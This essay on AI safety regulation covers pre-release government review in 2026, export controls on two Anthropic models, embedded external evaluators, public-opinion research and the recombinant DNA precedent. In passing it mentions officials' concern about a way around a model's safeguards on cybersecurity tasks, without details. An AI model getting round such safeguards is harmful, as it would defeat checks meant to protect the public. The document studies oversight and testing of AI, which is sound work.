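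These findings are now mainly of historical interest. They appeared before ChatGPT's release, when a manager could more easily treat AI as optional, and they concern intentions, not purchases. European firms have since adopted AI quickly while the AI Act was pending. According to Eurostat, the EU's statistics office, the share of firms with at least ten employees that used AI rose from 8 per cent in 2023 to 13.5 per cent in 2024. The prospect of the Act did not stop adoption, although adoption might have grown faster without it.

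Rules can also remove managers' reasons to wait. The doctors, police forces and insurers that Parker describes held back partly because they did not know who would be liable if AI went wrong. The managers in the experiment read about proposals, which create uncertainty about the law. A settled rule could reduce that uncertainty, so a study of firms before and after a law took effect might produce the opposite result.

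### Can the American government compel tests and refuse entry?

In Carpenter and colleagues' model, approval increases confidence only if the regulator can both compel tests and refuse or withdraw a product. In 2026, the US government acquired something like the power to refuse or withdraw AI products, but it is unclear whether it can compel tests.

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). In it, he first rejected "overly burdensome regulation" and praised faster adoption of AI, but he also called for a voluntary framework for developers to show the government their most capable models early. The lobbying firm BGR (2026) explains that officials would have up to 30 days with a model before the developer released it to other trusted partners. A rejected draft had allowed up to 90 days, which some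 industry officials wanted to cut to 14. The order was not intended to create a mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

Ten days later, the Commerce Department applied export controls to two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. CADE Project's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* notes that the directive required Anthropic to deny access only to foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationalities in real time, so it withdrew both models from everyone.

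The law firm Greenberg Traurig says officials were concerned about a possible way around the safeguards that limited Fable 5's use for certain cybersecurity tasks. Anthropic called the problem narrow and said it had received no detailed written support for the government's position. The government lifted the controls on 30 June after Anthropic added safeguards, according to the Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models*. Customers began to regain access the next day.

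OpenAI had planned an open launch for GPT-5.6, but on 26 June, at the government's request, it released the model only to a small group of partners. OpenAI said it had told the government who was taking part, while Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) says the government vetted the partners. If Stratfor is right, officials influenced who could use the model as well as when. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch.

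Conner calls the result a licensing system that is voluntary "in name only". That describes the government's power to refuse market entry reasonably well. No law required OpenAI to limit its launch, but the company had just seen the government force a competitor to restrict access to its best models. OpenAI may also have had its own reasons to cooperate, so its agreement does not prove that it acted out of fear.

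Compulsory testing is harder to find. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the June directive "entirely arbitrary" because it was not based on a formal testing process or an agreed threshold for when a model is too dangerous. The government also disrupted customers' work by acting after they had started using the models. Developers have less reason to run the tests that the approval model depends on if they do not know what would satisfy officials. Even so, the directive may have made Fable 5 safer, since Anthropic added safeguards before the model returned.

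Anthropic has supported giving the government "the ability to block unsafe deployments" through a transparent process set out in law, as quoted in EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026). The EU already has part of such a process. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can demand information about a general-purpose model, evaluate it and order its withdrawal, but developers do not need the Commission's approval before launch.

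### A review that nobody can read

The administration finished its framework in the summer of 2026 but did not publish it. The non-profit Protect Democracy sued for its release, as Allen explains in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026). On 30 October, the government replied that it would withhold all 30 records it had found, 60 pages in total. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) reports that they include a seven-page document dated 31 July and titled "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models". The government refused despite an agreement the two sides had reached in September, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

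Officials may have good reasons for some of this secrecy. One of the exemptions they cited protects classified information, and a detailed list of tests could show attackers what the government is worried about. But Conner points out in *The Many Open Questions* (2026) that the public cannot even tell which models the framework covers or who has seen it. A secret review can keep a dangerous model off the market, but it cannot do much to reassure people about the models that pass, because they do not know what passing means. It also gives people who distrust the administration no reason to change their minds. Conner worries that officials could favour political allies when deciding who gets early access.

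The delays were short, and they did not visibly reduce the pressure to deploy. Twelve days passed between GPT-5.6's limited release and the reported approval of its broad launch. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the limited release "bad news" and promised to make the model generally available as fast as possible. Stratfor warned that such limits could slow American innovation and help Chinese competitors, an argument that adds to the pressure. PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026) reports that some people in the industry missed the regulation of the Biden years, which suggests they minded unpredictable decisions more than rules.

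The June withdrawal could also help researchers separate the danger signal from the advertising effect. Anthropic's older models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed on sale, so customers had a substitute, as Americans did when officials paused the Johnson & Johnson vaccine. If the directive alarmed customers, they should have used Fable 5 less after 1 July than its earlier growth and the use of comparable models would predict. If the directive advertised the model's power, they should have used it more. Total use in June would be misleading because Fable 5 was unavailable for more than half of the month. Researchers would also have to allow for the new safeguards, which changed the product, and for customers who left because they feared another interruption, whatever they thought of the model's safety.

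### Evaluators inside the companies

AI companies have begun to let outside evaluators work in their offices. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic announced that it was giving staff of METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI, access similar to an employee's. It said it wanted to be publicly accountable but could not publish everything relevant to safety, since some of it would help malicious actors or competitors. A month later, OpenAI announced pilots with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

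The terms differ, as the table below shows. It draws on EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and the terms Mowshowitz quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

| | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
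|---|---|---|---|
| Scale | Six people | Six weeks | Six people for four months |
| Access | Similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams | A handful of models and selected internal evaluations | Agreed parts of training, testing and internal use |
| Company's control over publication | No veto, but it can require redactions in set categories and decides what falls within them | It can request redactions and bars results on internal-only models | It can request redactions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |
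| Can evaluators disclose the limits on their work? | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The right to disclose these limits has already proved useful. In November 2026, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR could freely publish its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other developers move faster. Because METR could disclose this, readers know that they are relying largely on its judgment and can decide how much to trust it.

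OpenAI's pilot provides less than the employee-level access Altman promised in September. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also found the programme much more restrictive than the pledge. Mowshowitz agrees but welcomes the pilot because OpenAI accepted it voluntarily and the evaluators are credible.

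Money could also affect the evaluators' independence. Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI for its pilot. Anthropic is paying the consultancy Accenture to evaluate it, although it acknowledges that pooled or government funding would be better, as Stanciuc reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026). Accenture is large enough not to depend on one client, but it also helps businesses deploy AI, so it has an interest in continued deployment. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic concedes that no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it. Without common methods, customers will struggle to compare reports on different companies.

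None of these evaluators has either of the powers in the approval model. OpenAI decides whether Transluce gets further access, and no evaluator can block a launch. Their main influence comes from what they publish. Transluce, for example, will report which of its requests OpenAI declined. Such reports could act like the voluntary seal that Rasmusen imagines for medicines, but only if customers avoid developers with bad reports or none. A good report may increase sales and so add to the pressure to deploy, while a bad one delays deployment only if the company, its customers or the government acts on it.

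Evaluators could encourage risk compensation inside a company if its staff test less because they expect outsiders to catch their mistakes. Anthropic says that the safety of its models remains its own responsibility. METR could check whether the company's staff are relying on evaluators in this way by recording over time how many serious problems they find before the evaluators do. Anthropic aims to propose by 15 December 2026 how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding, access and independence. Public funding would make evaluators less dependent on the companies they assess, but they would still need a law to compel tests and a regulator willing to refuse a model that failed.

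## Do safeguards that reassure the public last longer?

Later governments could repeal a law that let officials compel tests of AI models and refuse unsafe ones. Public trust might protect such a law or make it look unnecessary, and research on politics gives reasons to expect either.

### Defenders or complacency

The political scientist Eric Patashnik studied what happened to American reforms after Congress passed them. His cases included taxes, farm subsidies, airline deregulation and emissions trading, according to Brown University's summary of his book *Reforms at Risk*. In an interview with the Niskanen Center, a think tank, he says reforms tend to last when they give some groups a stake in them, lead firms or consumers to make investments they cannot easily reverse, and divide their opponents. Patashnik and Weaver (2020), in *Policy Analysis and Political Sustainability*, add that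 a policy can also create feedback that undermines it, and that analysts rarely check for this beforehand.

A trusted safety rule could gain defenders among the firms it regulates. A firm that has paid for testing may want its rivals to bear the same cost, and a firm whose customers look for official approval may fear losing those customers if the approval disappears.

Patashnik expects less from the general public. Voters defend benefits they can see, such as a pension, but coalitions are much harder to build around health regulations that slightly reduce the spread of disease. He also warns that polls taken when a law passes do not predict its future very reliably. Programmes are most vulnerable in their first decade, and according to a study he cites, about 15 per cent end within 20 years.

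The opposite prediction comes from Wlezien (1995), in *The Public as Thermostat*. A thermostat calls for heat when a room is colder than the chosen temperature and stops once the room is warm enough. In Wlezien's model, voters treat policy similarly. If *P\** is the amount of policy the typical voter wants and *P* is the amount in force, the demand for more is

*R* = *P\** − *P*.

The table applies this to a safety rule, with invented numbers on a scale of strictness from 0 to 100.

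| Situation | Strictness wanted (*P\**) | Strictness in force (*P*) | Demand for more (*R*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before a new law | 60 | 40 | +20 |
| The law takes effect | 60 | 55 | +5 |
| The law also makes people feel safer | 50 | 55 | −5 |
| A serious accident follows | 80 | 55 | +25 |

When the law takes effect, demand falls by three-quarters, although voters still want what they wanted before. They don't want to repeal the law. They would prefer looser rules only if the law also reassured them enough to lower *P\** below *P*, as in the third row.

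Wlezien tested the model on American opinion about defence and five areas of social spending. When Congress voted more money, support for further increases fell. *P\** also moved for defence, since people wanted more spending when they saw the Soviet Union as more of a threat. Wlezien expects the public to respond only where it can get reasonably accurate information, and safety rules are harder to follow than budgets. In the Niskanen Center's *How Does the Public Move Right When Policy Moves Left?* (2022), he and Stuart Soroka say that people learn the direction of policy from television and newspapers. A law that gets little coverage should therefore do little to satisfy public demand.

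Both predictions can come true. Voters may stop asking for more once a rule is in place, while the firms that have adapted to it start to defend it. But if voters lose interest and firms do not defend the rule, it is at risk. Patashnik thinks organised groups matter most in the long run, partly because they notice changes that ordinary citizens miss.

### Who wants AI regulated?

*Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) analysed a survey of 1,099 American adults from mid-2023. On a scale from 1 to 7, support averaged 4.79 for slowing AI development and 4.71 for banning some advanced AI. The next table shows how much support changes with a rise of one standard deviation (the typical spread of answers) in each attitude. The estimates adjust for the other attitudes and for age, income and similar traits.

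| Attitude | Support for slowing AI | Support for bans |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived risk from AI | +0.49 | +0.59 |
| Trust in government | +0.16 | +0.12 |
| Trust in AI companies | −0.14 | +0.05 (not significant) |
| Trust in AI technologies | −0.18 | −0.16 |

Trust in AI companies predicted opposition to bans, but not after the researchers accounted for perceived risk. People who trust these companies may oppose bans mainly because they see less danger.

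The result for government is less reliable than it looks, because two of the three questions behind it asked whether governments have the power to regulate AI, which is not quite the same as trusting them. Using only the direct question about trust shrinks both effects to 0.08. Without any adjustment, people who trusted governments were less keen on slowing AI, because most of them also trusted companies and AI itself.

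These figures suggest that a safeguard could weaken support for itself by reassuring people. Suppose it raises trust in government, companies and AI by 0.3 standard deviations each and lowers perceived risk by the same amount. Support for slowing AI would then change by 0.3 × (0.16 − 0.14 − 0.18 − 0.49), or about −0.2 standard deviations. That is a drop of 0.3 points on the seven-point scale, which would leave average support at about 4.5, still above the midpoint.

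This is an inference from the study, not one of its findings. Bullock and colleagues measured everything at one time, so they did not observe anyone becoming more trusting. They also asked about new restrictions, but someone who no longer wants AI slowed down may still want to keep the rule that reassured them.

Evidence from other countries supports only part of the inference. Czeglédi (2022), in *Why does the confidence in companies*, ran the same analysis on 289 national surveys from 113 countries. On average, people with more confidence in major companies wanted less government intervention, while confidence in the government made no consistent difference. Czeglédi suggests people judge markets by the intentions of the companies in them and overlook the ways regulation can fail.

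But the average effect was small. In most survey rounds, a rise of one standard deviation in confidence went with a fall of 0.04 to 0.08 in demand for intervention. The surveys also asked about state ownership, personal responsibility and competition, and someone can favour private ownership and still want the state to carry out safety inspections.

In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States in December 2025. Support for regulating AI was not significantly linked to trust in technology firms or the government. Support was higher among people who saw AI as a high risk, as in the American study. The two studies may disagree about trust because Lundgren and Tallberg asked only whether AI "requires regulation", and people can agree with that without wanting development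 to slow down.

Lundgren and Tallberg also asked people to choose between pairs of proposed rules with randomly varied features. Respondents chose safety-first proposals 12 percentage points more often than innovation-first ones. The preference was clear in every country except China, where it could have been due to chance. It was strongest among people who thought AI was risky, unpredictable or likely to affect them personally.

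Perceived risk is the most reliable predictor of support in both studies of AI. A safeguard that raises trust in AI companies may lose little support if people still think the technology is dangerous. It is more likely to lose support if it convinces them that the danger has gone.

### The recombinant DNA controversy

Biologists have seen a safeguard outlive the fear that prompted it. In the early 1970s, they learned to make recombinant DNA by joining DNA from different organisms. Some worried that an altered bacterium might cause cancer or resist antibiotics. In July 1974, Paul Berg of Stanford University and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off the most worrying experiments. Berg and Singer (1995) recall in *The recombinant DNA controversy* that all scientists observed this voluntary moratorium, although many disagreed with it.

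In February 1975, about 150 scientists met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, to decide how to resume recombinant DNA research. Distillations' *An Absolute Good?* (2025) describes four days of argument, which ended after lawyers warned the scientists that they could be personally liable for an accident. Nearly everyone then accepted a plan to match the precautions to the danger of each experiment.

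The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded most of the research, turned the plan into official guidelines in 1976. The guidelines banned some experiments and required two kinds of containment for the rest, as the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* explains. Physical containment ranged from ordinary good practice (P1) to airlocks, protective clothing and showers on leaving the laboratory (P4). Biological containment relied on weakened bacteria. At its middle level, no more than about one in 100 million bacteria could be expected to survive outside the laboratory.

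The NIH issued the guidelines on 23 June 1976. On the same day, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held a crowded hearing on Harvard University's plan to build a containment laboratory. The mayor, Alfred Vellucci, had been talking about Frankenstein. Two weeks later, the council voted 5–4 for a three-month halt to experiments that needed the two highest levels of physical containment, according to Science for the People's *Current Opinion*. It later extended the halt by three months.

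The council also appointed a board of residents, including a nun and an engineer, who heard more than 100 hours of testimony. The board recommended letting the research continue under the NIH guidelines with extra safeguards. In February 1977, the council agreed and rejected Vellucci's proposal for a complete ban (Dalton, *City Council Approves DNA Research*). Members of Congress had introduced 16 bills on the subject by 1978, but none became law.

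Within a few years, experience suggested that the danger was minimal, and the NIH relaxed its guidelines on recombinant DNA experiments. In 1995, Berg and Singer wrote that most of these experiments were unregulated and that good high schools taught them. Millions of experiments had produced no documented hazard to public health.

### Did the scientists' caution cause the alarm?

Reason's *The Scientists' Faustian Bargain* argued that molecular biologists had inadvertently prompted the calls for regulation by raising the alarm themselves. Philip Abelson, then the editor of *Science*, worried that the debate would disturb the public unnecessarily. The press reported on Asilomar before Cambridge and other cities tried to regulate recombinant DNA research, which is consistent with Reason's argument.

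The recombinant DNA case resembles the phone experiments, in which precautions against an unproven harm slightly raised perceived risk. People who had never heard of recombinant DNA learned that the scientists who understood it best had stopped work. Harvard's laboratory may have had a similar effect, because a building designed to keep organisms in suggests that they would be dangerous outside it.

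But the moratorium had been public for nearly two years before the Cambridge hearing. Science for the People, an activist magazine that took part in the campaign, attributed the hearings to an exposé in a local weekly and debate over Harvard's building plans. Vellucci had also long quarreled with Harvard. Berg and Singer blame popular fiction, especially *The Andromeda Strain*, and speculation by both serious and demagogic commentators. Some scientists were publicly predicting disaster, so the public would probably have heard about the risk even without a moratorium.

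Keeping quiet might also have caused greater distrust later. At the 1976 hearing, the MIT biologist Jonathan King said that anyone who claimed there was "absolutely no danger" was the last person he would trust with his health. Caution from scientists such as Berg probably drew attention to the hazard sooner, but nobody can tell how much of the fear it caused, because there was no comparable country where scientists continued the research without raising concerns.

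### Did flexible rules last better?

Berg and Singer credit the flexibility of the guidelines. Officials could start with strict rules because they knew they could relax them as evidence accumulated. Scientists had a reason to cooperate, and the National Library of Medicine says their responsible conduct did much to calm the public.

In Cambridge, the rules also gained the kind of defenders Patashnik describes. The Harvard Crimson's *Council Extends Regulations on DNA* reports that the council extended the rules to private firms in 1981 and made the firms share the cost of enforcement. Biogen, a young biotechnology company, moved to the city anyway. Its co-founder Phillip Sharp told GBH News that settled rules "took away a lot of uncertainty" (*Fifty years later, Cambridge hearings on gene editing inspire theater production*, 2026). MIT's *Beneath the biotech boom* adds that lenders and property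 developers needed a sign that long-term investment in laboratories made sense. Once they had built the laboratories, they had little to gain from reopening the debate over the rules.

Feldman and Lowe (2008) likewise conclude in *Consensus from Controversy* that Cambridge's biosafety ordinance, the most restrictive in the country, helped to anchor the industry there. But Cambridge also had Harvard and MIT, and might have attracted the firms under many different rules. Some people who praise the ordinance profited from the boom, including a former councillor who became a leading developer of laboratory buildings.

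The Cambridge Public Health Department's *Municipal Biosafety Oversight* (2023) says that residents feel protected by the process. It adds that recent disputes have been about noise, parking and housing, while fear drives the debates in nearby towns. This is the regulator's view of its own work, and decades of living beside laboratories without a disaster could have made residents feel just as safe.

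The flexible American system of guidelines survived, but without most of its original restrictions. Europe's rules on GM crops were much harder to change and stayed strict for over 20 years, even though the public lacked confidence in GM food. Flexibility seems to have helped the American system keep the support of the people it regulated, but rigid rules can also survive, even when the evidence no longer justifies them. Berg and Singer complain that some American agencies were still treating GM plants more strictly than conventionally bred ones for no good scientific reason.

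The City of Cambridge's *Recombinant DNA Ordinance* (2022) keeps the last version of the NIH guidelines in force in the city if the NIH abolishes them. A local government can preserve a safeguard that the national government abandons, unless national law forbids it.

### AI rules in 2026

Most Americans want more AI regulation. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026) reports that 65 per cent of 1,330 adults surveyed in February and March 2026 said the government had done too little to regulate AI, while 8 per cent said it had done too much. Wlezien measures demand by subtracting the "too much" share from the "too little" share, which gives 57 points here. Even among people who expected AI's effects to be very positive, 43 per cent said the government had done too little.

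If the thermostat model is right, a visible new law should reduce public demand for regulation, and politicians would be wrong to read that drop as a sign that voters no longer wanted the law.

The EU has postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, which were due to apply from August 2026, despite strong demand for regulation. The European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, partly because the technical standards that firms needed were not ready. The heads of more than 40 European companies had publicly asked for a two-year pause. Most Germans and Austrians had never heard of the Act, so few of them were likely to defend its timetable.

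The delay may also make the AI Act easier to weaken later. Patashnik says the American health reform of 2010 struggled at first partly because people saw its costs years before its main benefits arrived. Similarly, firms are already complaining about the expense of the AI Act's high-risk duties, but no job applicant or student has yet benefited from them. Firms that put off their preparations will also have less invested in keeping the rules. But duties that nobody could follow for lack of standards might have discredited the Act, so a short delay could help it last if the standards are finished in that time.

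In the United States, the dispute is partly about whether the federal government or the states should make the rules. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a proposed ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws from a budget bill. That December, President Trump signed an order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. In the Annenberg survey, 52 per cent wanted the federal government to take the lead on regulation. Most people also thought the government had done too little, so wanting federal leadership does not mean wanting state rules cancelled without a replacement.

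A national law could meet the demand for federal leadership and give firms the single set of rules many of them want. If it also overrode state laws, it would remove the kind of local protection that Cambridge wrote into its ordinance, and a later Congress could then abolish the safeguards everywhere.

Party politics threatens AI rules less than it threatens many other policies, at least for now. Patashnik says that laws passed with only one party's votes are more likely to be repealed. In the Annenberg survey, 77 per cent of Democrats and 53 per cent of Republicans said the government had done too little on AI. Of the eight issues tested, the parties differed least over who would better handle AI regulation. A law that both parties support now might therefore be safer from repeal than one that Congress passes after opinion has divided.

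### If no catastrophe comes

Some safeguards aim to prevent an AI catastrophe that has never happened. If none comes, people may decide that the danger was imaginary. They would sometimes be right, as they seem to have been about recombinant DNA. But there would also be no catastrophe if the safeguards had worked.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that people think there is an even chance that a technology could cause a catastrophe. If it could, the risk is 20 per cent a year without a safeguard and 5 per cent with one. After ten quiet years with the safeguard, Bayes' rule puts the chance that the technology is dangerous at

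0.5 × 0.95¹⁰ / (0.5 × 0.95¹⁰ + 0.5) ≈ 0.37.

Someone who forgets about the safeguard will use 0.80 instead of 0.95, get about 0.10, and be far too confident that the technology is safe. By the first calculation, removing the safeguard would raise the risk of a catastrophe in the following year from about 2 per cent to more than 7 per cent.

A decade without serious accidents is also weaker evidence of safety for AI than it was for recombinant DNA. Biologists repeated similar experiments millions of times, whereas AI developers keep releasing more capable models, and an old model's safety record is of little use in predicting what a new one might do.

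Others expect the opposite danger, that a serious incident will bring much harsher rules. For example, Congress brought medical devices under FDA control after the Dalkon Shield injuries, and the NRC broadened its oversight after Three Mile Island. Such examples probably make incidents seem more likely to lead to regulation than they are, because accidents that changed nothing attract less notice.

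If the thermostat model is right, rules made at the height of alarm could be fragile. In the earlier table, an accident raises the strictness people want to 80. If the government sets rules at 80 and the fear then fades until people want 60 again, the rules will be 20 points stricter than they want. Yet the medical device law has lasted for 50 years. Firms, doctors and investors have organised their work around it, which fits Patashnik's account better than the idea that support depends on remembering the injuries.

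The two views therefore concern different stages of regulation. Strict AI rules are easier to pass after an incident and easier to remove after a long period without one, if nobody has come to depend on them. Waiting for an incident is a poor way to get a safeguard if the first incident could be catastrophic.

Regulators could make the benefits easier to see by publishing the dangerous faults that their tests catch before release, which the secret American testing framework does not allow. Such reports might make people more worried about AI, but they would also give voters a reason to keep the tests. In the surveys, the people who saw the most risk also wanted regulation the most.
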